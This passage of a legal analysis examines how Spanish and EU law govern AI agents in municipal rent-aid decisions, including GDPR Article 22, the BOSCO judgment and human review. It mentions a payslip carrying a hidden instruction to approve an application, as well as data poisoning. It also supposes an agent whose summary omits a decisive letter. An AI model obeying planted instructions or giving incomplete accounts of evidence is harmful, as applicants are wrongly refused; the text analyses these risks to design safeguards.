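A log entry must include the identifier of the user or entity, the date and time, the information concerned, the type of event and whether it succeeded. For Ana's file, it might record that the agent opened the payslip at 10:02 and saved a draft refusal at 10:03. It would not show why the agent used 15,600 euros instead of 14,200. Article 24 also restricts the log to what the council strictly needs to investigate improper or unauthorised activity, so the entry is not intended to record the reasons for a decision.

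These entries can still serve as evidence of whether an official opened the payslip before approving the refusal. At the medium level of traceability and above, somebody must review the logs periodically for abnormal patterns, and only authorised staff may see or delete them. The council must also set a retention period. The decree doesn't specify a length, so the minimum has to come from other rules, such as the AI Act's six months for high-risk systems.

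At low levels of integrity and authenticity, the council may use any type of electronic signature that the law recognises, including a secure verification code. At the high level, the signer must add a second factor, either something the signer knows, such as a PIN, or a biometric, such as a fingerprint. This requirement is far easier for an official to meet than for software that seals decisions unattended. Lending the agent the mayor's certificate and PIN would not solve the problem, because each refusal would then carry the mayor's personal signature on a decision the mayor never saw.

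The scheme requires time stamps, which prove that a record existed at a given moment, only if traceability is high, and then only for information that might serve as electronic evidence. A council with a medium system could still use them for approvals, to help show that an official reviewed the file before the notice went out.

### Monitoring and audit

Every system must collect security events automatically. The decree also provides for systems that respond to certain situations with predetermined actions, such as ending a process or blocking an account. For high-category systems, the council must also look for anomalous behaviour and monitor the volume and frequency of queries. This monitoring should raise an alarm if an agent that usually opens forty files a day suddenly opens five thousand. But an agent that wrongly refused forty applicants a day while acting within its permissions might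 never trigger one, so the people who supervise the content of decisions cannot rely on security monitoring to find mistakes.

Medium and high systems need an audit at least every two years, and passing it leads to certification. Basic systems need only a self-assessment, which the staff who run them may carry out. Auditors check, among other things, that the authority has appointed separate people to the roles, analysed the risks and applied the measures. They examine records and staff knowledge, but they do not recalculate individual decisions, such as the amount of someone's rent aid. Spain's public audit offices also use the ENS as a reference for their own checks, as in ASOCEX's *GPF-OCEX 5313 Revisión de los controles básicos de ciberseguridad* (2026).

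A substantial modification that could affect the required security measures triggers an extraordinary audit. Giving a drafting agent the power to send notices would probably qualify, since it creates new ways to misuse the system. It is less clear whether a routine model update would qualify, and if every update required an audit, councils would soon stop updating their models.

### Binding rules and advice on AI

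The decree is binding, as are the technical security instructions that the responsible minister approves under it. The CCN's guides generally are not, but auditors use them, and the decree makes some obligatory for specific matters. For example, cloud service suppliers must comply with the measures in the relevant guides.

In June 2026 the CCN published guidance on attackers' use of AI, covering the risks and recommended controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cryptologic Centre adopted good practices against the offensive AI model* (2026). Stackscale's *Offensive AI forces companies to rethink continuous security* identifies it as guide BP/36. The guide is about cyberattacks, so it helps the council protect Ana's data but has little bearing on whether an agent may decide her case.

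AEPD's *Resumen básico de obligaciones y recomendaciones para la gestión de IAG* (2026), published in January, gives more direct advice. It lists duties and recommendations for the Spanish data protection agency's own use of generative AI, including categorising these systems under the ENS and applying the controls for the resulting level. The list does not bind Ana's council, but the council has to categorise its agent anyway because the decree applies to any information system in the public sector and makes no exception for language models.

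The same list is much stricter than the ENS about human involvement. A person must review and validate AI-generated content before agency staff use it in decisions or in any text with legal effects. The agency also wants records that let someone verify the logic and context of each AI-based decision, which ordinary security logs do not allow. The human review requirement comes from the agency's internal policy, although readers could attribute it to the ENS because the list mentions the ENS close to these rules.

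*Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (AEPD, February 2026) introduces the data protection issues that arise when an organisation processes personal data through agents. If a data protection assessment calls for stronger measures than the ENS does, the decree gives those measures priority. A council with a basic system might therefore need to link its agent to a known person after all, if the assessment shows that applicants would otherwise be at risk.

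The *Decálogo de seguridad en la IA agéntica*, from the Spanish information-security association ISMS Forum, holds that classic cybersecurity measures apply fully to agents. This supports using the ENS as a starting point, but agents also face attacks that the 2022 measures hardly cover. To protect against malicious code, the decree requires every outside file to be checked before anyone works with it. An ordinary virus scanner would let through a payslip with a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the application, because the payslip contains no such code.

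AESIA's (2025) non-binding guide to the cybersecurity duties in Article 15 of the AI Act describes how attackers can corrupt an AI system's training data, craft inputs that cause wrong predictions, or extract information about the people in the data. One of its examples is an automatic aid-granting system. The guide does not cover general cybersecurity, which AESIA advises organisations to deal with separately. For a Spanish public body, the ENS covers much of it.

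BOE's consolidated text of the decree includes amendments up to 6 November 2024, and anyone drafting a contract should check for later ones. NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, may also bring changes. The Ministry of Science's policy of December 2025 lists NIS2 among the rules it follows, along with the 2018 decree-law that implemented the previous directive, but no Spanish statute that implements NIS2. Such a statute could change how councils report security incidents or who supervises their security, but it would probably not require an official to decide on rent aid.

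## Reasons, explanations and review by a person

Ana is entitled to comment before the council makes its decision and to receive reasons with it, whatever software the council uses and whoever signs. Law 39/2015 requires both, with no exception for automated cases.

### The hearing

When the council automates a decision, it usually cannot skip the hearing under Article 82, because the decision no longer rests only on what Ana put forward. Ana supplied her payslip, but the council fetched her tax record from another administration, and a risk score would come from its own software. Using either the tax record or a risk score entitles her to see the file and respond.

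A hearing serves its purpose only if the answer can be considered. Suppose Ana writes that the payslip includes extra pay for covering a colleague's leave, and that the cover has ended. A fixed-rule program has no field for this, so the council would need an official to consider it. A language model could read her letter and adjust the figure. Article 82 does not say who must read the letter, though Ponce Solé interprets the right to be heard as including a human response.

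### What counts as a reason

Article 35 requires a brief statement of the facts and legal grounds for several kinds of act, including those that limit rights or legitimate interests, decide appeals or exercise a discretionary power. Ana's refusal therefore needs reasons. The award of her supplement also needs them, even though it is favourable, because the council has discretion over it.

Article 35 applies to automated acts too, as Spain's Supreme Court confirmed in its judgment on the BOSCO program, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). Here is an invented refusal that would fail:

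> After an automated check of the data held by the public administrations, the system found you ineligible for rent aid under the bylaw.

It states a result and names the tool that produced it. Ana can't tell whether the council used the wrong year, counted a bonus or confused her with somebody else, so she doesn't know what to dispute. An adequate version takes a few more lines:

> The council refuses your application because your income is above the limit of 15,000 euros in article 5 of the bylaw, which counts income in the year you apply. Your tax record shows 14,200 euros, but that was for last year. Your September payslip shows basic pay of 1,300 euros, which makes 15,600 euros over twelve months. You told us this included a bonus, but your employer's breakdown lists none. You have one month to ask the governing board to reconsider, or two months to go to the administrative court.

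Ana can see from this that the council multiplied one month's pay by twelve, so she has a good appeal if her contract ends in October. Reasons can be adequate but wrong, and one purpose of giving them is to let her show the mistake.

The authority may also adopt somebody else's report as its reasons if it incorporates the report in the decision. An agent's written analysis of the payslip could serve as such a report, but a score of 83 could not because it contains no facts.

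When reviewing reasons under Article 35, a judge compares them with the file and the law, and does not investigate how the official actually reached the decision. It therefore matters less that a language model's explanation may not describe what led to its answer. The greater risk is a false fact. If a draft refusal mentions a breakdown from the employer but nobody asked the employer for one, the reason may sound plausible, but nothing in the file supports it. Somebody has to check each stated fact against a document.

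### Good administration

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the right to be heard, access to one's file and the administration's duty to give reasons. It applies only to EU institutions and bodies. But in H.N., a 2014 Irish asylum case, the Court of Justice held that the right to good administration reflects a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they implement EU law. A Spanish region that pays farm subsidies is clearly implementing EU law, but a council that pays rent aid under its own bylaw probably isn't, at least as regards the merits of the aid.

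This gap does Ana little harm, because Spanish courts apply a domestic principle of good administration. The Tribunal Supremo derives it from the constitutional ban on arbitrary action, the duty to serve the general interest objectively, and judicial control of the administration. The court treats the principle as a source of enforceable rights, with matching duties that include transparency. In the BOSCO case it used the principle to read the exceptions to public access narrowly. It did not infer that a person must take the decision, so defenders of the reserve of humanity can cite the judgment only to show that the principle is important.

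### Three rights to an explanation

Reasons justify an outcome. Two EU rules give people something different, an account of what the software did.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this provision on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

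The credit agency also claimed trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national rule under which trade secrets always prevail is incompatible with the GDPR. If a council's supplier refuses to explain its model, the council therefore can't rely on that refusal alone to deny Ana an explanation.

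Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to have the deployer of a high-risk AI system explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will mainly help people when an official has signed a decision that an AI system proposed.

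| | Spanish duty to give reasons | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Any party to the procedure, companies included | The individual whose data the system used | A person adversely affected by the decision |
| Against what | Refusals, penalties, discretionary acts and others, whoever decides | Solely automated decisions, including by fixed-rule programs | Decisions based on a listed high-risk AI system, even if an official signs |
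| When | In the decision itself, without a request | On request, normally with an answer within a month | On request, after the decision |
| What Ana would learn | Why 15,600 euros counts as her income | How the software used her payslip, and that 600 euros less would have changed the result | That an AI system chose the payslip figure and an official accepted it |

Ana will probably have to wait to use Article 86, because it depends on the high-risk classification, which starts to apply to Annex III uses on 2 December 2027. Until then, if an official gives real consideration to an agent's draft and signs it, neither EU right clearly entitles her to be told about the agent. She can rely only on the reasons given for the decision, which don't have to mention software.

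Article 23 of Law 15/2022, Spain's general equality statute, covers this gap only in general terms. Where technically feasible, administrations must favour mechanisms that address bias, transparency and accountability in their decision-making algorithms. They must also promote impact assessments to detect discrimination, and give priority to transparency and to decisions that people can interpret. Verbs such as "favour" and "promote" give an applicant nothing specific to demand. The Tribunal Supremo cited the article in the BOSCO case as one of several signs that Spanish and EU law lean towards openness, and its main use in court is probably to support arguments of that kind.

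Other parts of the same statute may help Ana more. If she can show credible signs of discrimination, the council has to justify the difference in treatment, and a discriminatory act is void. But these signs are hard for her to find because she sees only her own case.

### The BOSCO case

BOSCO shows what can happen when a program gives results without reasons. Spain gives "vulnerable consumers" a discount on their electricity bills. Under the rules the court examined, the discount was 35 per cent, or 50 per cent for the severely vulnerable. Most people qualify by income, with higher limits in cases such as disability or gender violence. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

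The applicant writes to an electricity supplier, which enters the data in BOSCO, a program run by the ministry responsible for energy. The program checks the data against public databases and reports that the person meets the requirements, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The supplier must follow the result. Under the ministerial order, it must reject an application the program cannot check, although the first judge in the case understood that such applicants would be asked for documents instead. The program gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check, so a person it finds ineligible is told only the result and must complain to the consumer services.

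After the new rules required everybody to reapply, about 1.5 million people received the discount, compared with 2.4 million before and an estimated 4.5 million who met the conditions. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), published by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software, reports these figures from AlgorithmWatch. They don't measure BOSCO's errors, because the rules had also become stricter and some people will not have reapplied.

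The better evidence concerns particular groups. BOSCO wrongly refused widowed people, and Civio, the transparency foundation that brought the case, reported that the program also asked large families for consent the rules did not require.

Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code on 17 September 2018. After getting no answer, it complained to the Transparency Council, the national body for access to information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry handed over a functional analysis and a set of test cases. Civio went to court for the rest and lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 11 September 2025. By then the council had changed its position on algorithms and withdrawn from the appeal.

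### What the Supreme Court decided

The lower courts had accepted that the State's copyright protected the code. The Supreme Court agreed that the program was copyrighted, as Civio conceded at the hearing, but held that copyright alone could not justify refusing to disclose it. The transparency statute requires the authority to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest in it. The harm was slight because the State had written the program to carry out a public task and was not competing in any market, while the public interest was strong because the discount protects poor households. The Court suggested that a ban on redistribution or a duty of confidentiality could reduce the remaining risk, but did not impose either in its order.

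On security, the State relied on expert reports, including one from the National Cryptologic Centre, which said that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more serious. The Court accepted this as a fact but reasoned that if a risk common to all programs were decisive, it would prevent access to every one of them. The code contained no applicants' data, and outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite the same general risk.

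The State had described BOSCO as an auxiliary tool, but the Tribunal Supremo found that BOSCO makes the decision, since the suppliers only pass on the result. It cited a 2024 ruling in which the Spanish data protection agency classified BOSCO as solely automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court did not object to automation itself, which it called useful for efficient public services, but it observed that errors in an automatic program multiply and that the lack of reasons makes them harder to detect. It said that the reasons for an automated act lie in the parameters that determine the code.

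Dun & Bradstreet and BOSCO differ on what explanation is enough because the applicants had different aims. CK wanted to understand one result, and the Court of Justice considered a formula too little for that. Civio wanted to check whether a program followed the law for everyone, so a functional explanation was too little in BOSCO. A council may owe both a plain account to Ana and enough technical detail for an outside expert to test the program.

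### What it left undecided

The judgment is more cautious than Civio's later statement that it now applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. It states that transparency "may require", on occasion, access to source code. The court also weighed the circumstances of one program, BOSCO, which the State owned, which applied published rules and which no independent authority was checking. A council that rents an agent from a private company would face a stronger claim to intellectual property, and an effective supervisor might make public access seem less necessary.

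The Court also did not rule on whether BOSCO makes the errors Civio described, whether the State had a valid exception under Article 22 for using it, or what should happen to anyone it wrongly refused. It did not require an official to review refusals either. Publishing the code might reveal a mistake in the treatment of widows, but somebody would still have to correct each widow's case.

Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, calls the judgment a turning point. He admits that most Spanish scholars have rejected his view that algorithms work as regulations and need to be published in the same way. The Court reached disclosure, the result he favours, but it relied on the ordinary rules on public information and expressly agreed with the State that BOSCO is neither a regulation nor an administrative act. If it had accepted his view, publication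 would be the rule for every such program, without a foundation having to litigate for seven years.

For systems that learn, Boix Palop wants disclosure to include training data and all available technical parameters. The council may not have these for a language model, but it does have the instructions it wrote, the test results and the record of what the agent did in a case. Somebody checking rent-aid decisions would probably learn more from those than from the model's code.

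The Court ordered the ministry to hand over BOSCO's code, but it is unclear whether the ministry has done so. Civio's undated case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, lists the ruling as the latest event and records no delivery, and FSFE did not mention one in February 2026.

### Secrecy at the tax agency

The tax agency's software is much more strongly protected from disclosure. Article 116 of the General Tax Law makes the annual tax control plan confidential, though the agency may publish the plan's general criteria. Article 170 of Royal Decree 1065/2007 extends this confidentiality to the computer tools and other systems that select taxpayers for inspection. The agency may not reveal them even to the taxpayers concerned.

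There is a good reason to treat these systems differently from BOSCO. The conditions for the electricity discount are public, so reading BOSCO's code does not help anyone cheat. But a taxpayer who knew that the software flags deductions above a certain amount could claim slightly less to avoid being flagged. Selection also comes before the tax authority makes any finding, and a taxpayer who has to pay more must still receive reasons for the assessment.

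A blanket secrecy rule fits badly with the BOSCO judgment, which requires an authority to justify each limit in the particular case. The Tribunal Supremo noted that the transparency statute gives way where another statute has its own access rules. The General Tax Law is a statute, but it mentions the confidential plan rather than the software, whose secrecy comes from a regulation. An applicant could argue that the tax agency must therefore weigh the interests. The agency would reply that the regulation only spells out what a confidential plan involves, and it could also rely on the transparency statute's exception for inspection and control. That exception failed in BOSCO because nobody had given reasons for applying it, but the tax agency could give some.

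The BOSCO judgment leaves this question open. A reasonable compromise would be to let a judge or an independent auditor examine the selection system in confidence, much as Dun & Bradstreet requires for trade secrets. They could then check whether the system singles out a neighbourhood or a nationality, without the agency publishing the thresholds.

### Does an appeal count as human intervention?

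Ana learns what to dispute from the reasons and explanations. If software alone refused her, the GDPR safeguards should also include a person who can reconsider the case. Many administrations would say she already has this because she can appeal.

The argument has some merit. Asking the council to reconsider is free and requires no lawyer. Ana can add documents and arguments, and the competent body has full power to change the result and must give reasons for its answer. If the first decision was automated, the official who prepares that answer may be the first person to look at her file. The GDPR does not require human intervention to happen before the decision or to have its own procedure.

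Timing is the first difficulty. Ana has one month to appeal and the council has another to reply, so two rent payments may fall due before she hears anything. The law obliges the council to answer, but if it doesn't, she may treat the appeal as rejected and go to court. In that case no person has intervened at all. By contrast, somebody who makes a request under Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR must normally hear within a month what the organisation has done, or why it has done nothing. (The organisation can extend the period by two months for complex requests.)

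An appeal has to allege, at least in substance, that the decision is unlawful, but an applicant may only want someone to look at a payslip again. The authority should read an informal complaint generously, but a person who misses the one-month deadline loses the right to appeal, and people who receive an unexplained refusal are especially likely to miss it.

Reconsideration goes back to the body responsible for the refusal. The GDPR allows this, since the intervention is supposed to come from the organisation that made the decision. But the reviewer needs to really consider the case, including anything Ana adds. An official who just reruns the program and confirms its answer has not done this. The council could even try to automate the appeal, since Article 41 of Law 40/2015 does not require a person to decide it.

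A human judge can review the decision in court, but this comes too late and costs too much to be the ordinary safeguard. Although individuals pay no court fee, they must pay for a lawyer unless they qualify for legal aid, and the loser may have to pay the other side's costs. Few people will take that risk over some months of rent aid.

On balance, the ordinary appeal is not enough, mainly because it can end without anyone having read the file if the administration doesn't reply. A bylaw that entitles applicants to an official's review could make up for this if it set a short deadline and required the official to work from the documents. BOSCO's arrangement looks weaker than an ordinary appeal because its rules send people to the consumer services, which do not run the program and did not refuse the discount.

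### A right to ask for an official

Academic proposals for an EU code of administrative procedure would give anyone who receives an automated decision a separate right to have an official review it on request. The idea of such a code is older than the concern with AI. ReNEUAL, a network of administrative law scholars, published model rules in 2014, and the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation in 2016, but the Commission did not take it up.

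Such a right would suit decisions made in large numbers. Officials would not have to confirm millions of correct results, and people would not have to prepare a legal challenge to get a mistake noticed. It would work only if the decision included a statement that software had made it and reasons specific enough to show the mistake, and it would not help people who never complain. For refusals of basic aid, Tahirí Moreno's proposal to check every unfavourable result before it takes effect would protect these people better, though it would take far more staff time.

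An EU code would not apply to Ana's council in any case, because the treaty article on which Parliament based its draft, Article 298 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, concerns the EU's own administration. A general right to have an official review municipal decisions would have to come from Spanish law, most naturally through an amendment to Law 39/2015, which already sets the time limits and the effects of administrative silence that cause most of the problems.

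## Dividing a case between a software agent and an official

The rules are easier to apply to a single step than to a whole system. An agent handling Ana's application might search the tax register, write her a letter and draft a refusal within the same minute, and the law treats these acts very differently. At each step, the official may have one of four roles. The official may have to decide, which means working out the outcome from the documents, or approve, which means accepting, changing or rejecting an act the agent proposes before it can take effect. In other steps, the official may be free to review the act afterwards or may not need to act at all.

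Approving a refusal written by a software agent can take an official as much work as deciding the case. If her approval is the only thing that keeps the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR, she has to consider the case as fully as if she had written the refusal herself.

### Six questions in order

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the step have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, directly or because a later decision will normally follow it? | Go on | Nobody need act on it; go to question 5 |
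| 2. Does it involve a discretionary power? | A person decides | Go on |
| 3. Does the council have a valid authorisation to automate it? | Go on | A person decides and signs |
| 4. Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? | Without an exception, a person decides, or approves after real consideration; with one, a person reviews on request | Go on |
| 5. Is the system high-risk under the AI Act? | Trained staff oversee it and can stop it | No extra duty |
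| 6. Can the council undo the step without loss to the person affected? | A person may review afterwards | A person approves first |

A later answer can add a requirement for human involvement, but it cannot remove one that an earlier answer imposed. For example, if an official has to assess Ana's social need, that requirement still applies even though the council could reverse a bad assessment the next day.

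The first question includes indirect effects because, under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can itself be the decision if others draw strongly on it. The answer to the second question is law in Catalonia and the Balearic Islands, though the two word their reasons differently. Elsewhere the point is disputed, and the same answer is the prudent one.

A Social Security resolution published in June 2024 (BOE, 2024) is a convenient model for the third question because it lists what an authorisation must specify, from the procedure concerned to the body responsible for appeals. A council that cannot specify every item should answer "no" until it can, even though a court might forgive a minor gap.

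Most councils will fail at the fourth question. Article 41 alone probably does not provide the safeguards that the GDPR requires of an authorising law, so unless a statute or bylaw provides them, a person has to be involved in every refusal and every award. This requirement does not apply to a company's application, because Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals.

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and they do not require a person to take part in each case. The sixth question is mostly a matter of prudence, and the council should answer it from the applicant's point of view. The council can revoke an unlawful refusal in an afternoon, but Ana may have lost the flat by then.

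### Ana's application, stage by stage

Suppose the council has named the bodies that Article 41 requires, but no bylaw entitles applicants to human review and the region has no rules of its own on automation. The council then has no exception under Article 22 that it can safely rely on.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the official does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Sorts them and extracts figures, with the page each came from | Need not act, but later checks the figures that matter | Prudence |
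| Checking registers | Queries the tax record and the register of residents | Need not act | The law allows it |
| Asking for a missing paper | Sends a standard request for a listed document | Need not act; approves any unusual request | The law allows the request; the approval is prudence |
| Noticing the income conflict | Reports both figures and possible explanations | Decides which figure counts | Law |
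| Holding the hearing | Sends Ana the file and records her reply | Reads the reply | Law |
| Assessing social need | Collects facts but gives no score | Decides | Law; withholding the score is prudence |
| Proposing | Drafts the text around the official's finding | Writes the finding first, then checks and approves the draft | Real consideration is law; the order is prudence |
| Deciding | Nothing | The competent body decides and signs | Law |
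| Notifying | Sends the signed text | Need not act | The law allows it |
| Appeal | Assembles the file and calculates the deadlines | A different official reconsiders the case; the competent body decides | Reconsideration is law; the different official is prudence |

Cerrillo and Velasco report that automated register checks are already routine in Spain. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent chooses its own query, so it could request data for the wrong tax year. The council can avoid this by fixing the year in a rule that the agent cannot change.

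The official matters most in resolving the income conflict. The income ceiling is rule-bound, so question 2 does not require a person, but choosing between 14,200 and 15,600 euros determines whether Ana qualifies. The agent could still ask her at once whether the payslip includes a bonus, provided that not replying does not affect her application.

The hearing must take place whether the agent or an official handles the case. Article 22 indirectly requires a person to read Ana's reply, because an official who ignored her explanation would not have considered all the relevant data. For the social assessment, the agent can gather information on the rent and the household, along with the social services report. A score would add little to these facts and could sway the official before she has weighed them.

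Under the sixth question, the agent can still send a notification, even though delivery cannot be undone, because the competent body has already approved the text by signing it. The only remaining condition is that the agent sends exactly what the body signed.

If Ana had no payslip and her tax record were the only evidence, an official would need to spend much less time on the income test. A fixed-rule program could then grant the basic aid by itself, provided a bylaw authorised automated awards and guaranteed review on request. An official would still decide on the supplement.

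### Closing a case for missing papers

Closing an application because a document did not arrive within the ten days mostly involves comparing dates. The General Treasury of the Social Security has automated this step under a resolution published in the BOE on 29 June 2024, and it may also seem suitable for a software agent.

A fixed-rule program checks for documents on a list, whereas an agent may work out for itself what a file lacks. It could conclude that Ana's case needs a breakdown of pay from her employer, ask for one and close the file when none arrives. Closing the file would be unlawful, because Article 68 of Law 39/2015 allows closure only when the application lacks something the rules require it to contain. The breakdown is extra evidence about a disputed fact, so if Ana does not provide it, the council has to decide on the evidence it has.

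The request itself may also be wrong. Under Article 28 of the same law, Ana does not have to supply documents that any Spanish administration has produced or that the council already holds, and the council can normally fetch them unless she objects. An agent that fails to connect to the tax register might ask her for the tax record instead and then penalise her for the failed connection.

She may never have seen the letter. If she has chosen electronic notification and does not open the message within ten calendar days, the law treats her as having rejected it, and the procedure continues. Under Article 73, a late reply still counts if it arrives before, or on the day of, the notification that the deadline has passed, and there is a good argument that this applies to missing documents too. An agent that closes files at midnight and sends the notices two days later would have to check for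 new documents in between.

An official at Ana's council must therefore approve any closure. The law requires this because no exception under Article 22 applies. Approval would be prudent even if one did, because a person whose application is closed may have to wait a year for the next round of aid. The official has to check that the rules required the document, that no administration already had it, that the request reached Ana and that nothing came in by another route. If 60 applications in 1,000 get this far and each check takes five minutes, the checks take five hours a year.

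### The queue and administrative silence

An agent can also decide who gets no answer. Spanish law limits how long each procedure can take. The limit is three months if the procedure's own rules set none, and normally no more than six. If the time runs out without an answer, Article 24 of Law 39/2015 lets the applicant treat the application as granted, unless a statute provides the opposite. The General Subsidies Law of 2003 does so for subsidies. Municipal rent aid is usually a subsidy, so Ana would have to treat silence as a refusal.

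Suppose 1,200 people apply on the day the scheme opens, officials settle 40 applications a week, and the limit is six months, or about 26 weeks. By the deadline, officials have settled 1,040 applications, and the other 160 applicants have heard nothing. Those 160 are the last to have applied if the council works in order of arrival, but if an agent puts the easiest files first, they are the people with irregular wages, several employers or contradictory evidence, including Ana. Nobody has refused her application, and no document records that she earns too much.

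Sorting by difficulty is defensible because, when everyone has the same deadline, taking the shortest files first gets the most people an answer in time. Fewer than 160 might then miss out. But this puts people with complicated lives last, which is a choice about whom public aid should reach first.

Article 71 of *Ley 39/2015, de 1 de octubre, del Procedimiento Administrativo Común* (BOE, 2015) requires officials to handle similar cases strictly in the order in which they began, unless the head of the unit gives a reasoned order to the contrary and leaves a record of it. An agent can apply such an order, for example "applicants with an eviction date go first", but it cannot invent its own criterion because it is not the head of a unit. This legal requirement applies equally to spreadsheets and language models. Breaching it exposes the official responsible to disciplinary proceedings, but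 would not by itself get Ana her aid.

The newer rules on automation cover the queue poorly. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 concerns acts, and silence is not an act. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting priorities for emergency services, but not for public benefits. A system that only orders files may therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, unless it orders them by how likely people are to qualify. There is a better argument that Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the ranking determines who receives a refusal by silence, it plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. No court has yet had to decide this, and a council would reply that Ana can still get a decision.

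If the council misses the deadline and its silence counts as refusal, the mistake can be partly corrected. The council must still decide, and its late decision can grant the aid. The applicant can also appeal against the silence at any time, without the usual one-month limit. The mistake is harder to correct where silence counts as approval, because a late decision can only confirm what the applicant obtained. If the applicant lacked an essential requirement, the council has to go through a formal review to take the benefit back.

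Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agents working for citizens could make applying so easy that administrations receive more applications than they can process. The best protection against missed deadlines is a simple program, separate from the agent, that compares dates, moves any file with a month left to the top of the queue and alerts the official in charge. Law 39/2015 makes that official directly responsible for meeting deadlines.

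### A summary without the decisive document

Ana's file now contains fourteen documents. In the eleventh, a letter, her employer confirms that her September payslip included extra pay for covering a colleague and that the cover has ended. The agent summarizes the tax record, the payslip and Ana's claim about a bonus, but leaves out the letter and writes that no evidence supports the claim. The official, who has plenty of time, checks the summary against the tax record and the payslip, finds that it describes both correctly, and refuses the aid.

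Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which the official can find by comparing the summary with the documents. She could verify every line of this summary and still not notice that it leaves out a letter.

The refusal is unlawful because the authority must consider the documents Ana filed before the hearing. A court would probably treat it as a human decision containing an error, not a solely automated decision, since the official weighed real evidence and reached her own view. That could change if officials routinely worked from summaries and never opened the files, because they could then base any disagreement with the agent only on the evidence it had included.

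The summary may not be available on appeal, since Law 39/2015 keeps notes and drafts out of the administrative file. Tahiri proposes classifying algorithmic decisions as administrative acts that must form part of the file so that others can review them. This is persuasive for the summary on which the official relied, because a judge who could compare it with the fourteen documents would find the gap in minutes. It would be less sensible to include every intermediate note that an agent produces, because the employer's letter could again be overlooked among them.

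A simple precaution is to take the list of documents from the registry instead of from the agent. If the registry lists fourteen documents and the summary covers only thirteen, an ordinary program can block the file until somebody opens the missing one. This check would miss a letter that the summary mentions but describes wrongly, so the official should still open every document that bears on the disputed fact, at least before a refusal. The law requires her to consider those documents, but the council can decide how to ensure that she does.

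### A reasoned draft that the official signs unchanged

The law would treat two identically worded refusal letters to Ana differently depending on how the official reviewed her case. Suppose one official reads the payslip first, notes "basic pay 1,300, no proof of bonus", and then finds that the agent's draft agrees with her. Her reading and her note make the refusal a human decision. If another official opens the draft, thinks it reads well and signs after twenty seconds, the refusal is arguably a solely automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits because the council has no exception.

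A council has reason to be stricter with an agent's drafts than with the ones that mayors have always signed, because a case officer wrote those and can answer for them.

A well-reasoned draft offers little reassurance that the decision is correct, because a model asked to justify a refusal will usually produce a decent justification and would do nearly as well if asked to justify an award.

The council should not measure the official's involvement by the number of edits she makes. Changing a few words would not prove that she had considered the case, and we would expect a careful official to sign a draft unchanged when the tax record shows 9,000 euros and nothing contradicts it. Besides having her write her finding first, the council could have the agent draft both a refusal and an award, each with its best reasons, and make her choose. This doubles the reading, so it suits the few files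 that are in doubt.

### The data protection agency's rules for itself

The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), which might have to judge an arrangement like this one, has adopted rules for its own staff. Its *Política general para el uso de IA generativa en procesos administrativos* (2025) starts from an "AI first" strategy but rules out any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The agency applies the precautionary principle so that this ban also covers doubtful cases. When a system supports decisions that affect people's rights, a person must always validate and control the result beforehand.

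This is stricter than the law, because the agency has chosen not to use the exceptions in Article 22. The policy covers only generative AI and binds only the agency. It does not claim to interpret the AI Act, though the agency says it considers none of its planned uses high-risk. Ana's council cannot rely on that conclusion, because the agency does not award benefits.

The unit that wants a new use of AI makes the case for it, the agency's AI lead analyses the risks and runs a trial, the data protection officer and others review the plan, and the president approves it. Substantial changes go through the same process. The user and a colleague must both review any text meant for a superior or for publication. Under that rule, two people would read a draft decision before it reached the person who signs it.

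The most useful requirement for a council is to assess whether staff workloads allow effective intervention. For example, if 850 of 1,000 rent-aid files have consistent evidence and take two minutes each, and the other 150 take twenty minutes each, an official needs about 78 hours, or roughly two working weeks. A council that has set aside only two days can tell in advance that the official will sign most files without adequate review. The agency's policy sets no threshold, so each unit has to judge how much time is enough.

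An annex of 11 December, AEPD (2025), rates possible uses by the harm a failure could do:

| Use | Rating |
|---|---|
| Summarising public documents | Low |
| Summarising internal documents or ones with personal data | Medium |
| Classifying and summarising complaints and other incoming documents | Medium |
| Drafting decisions, reports or technical guides | Medium to high |
| Alerts that set priorities among complaints | High |
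| Supporting the handling of case files and data-breach notices | High |

The agency rates setting priorities above drafting decisions, which makes sense because a delay can harm an applicant. Its medium rating for summaries is more doubtful. The annex defines a medium rating as one where a failure would have no legal or significant consequences for anyone, but the employer's letter in Ana's file shows how a faulty summary can have both.

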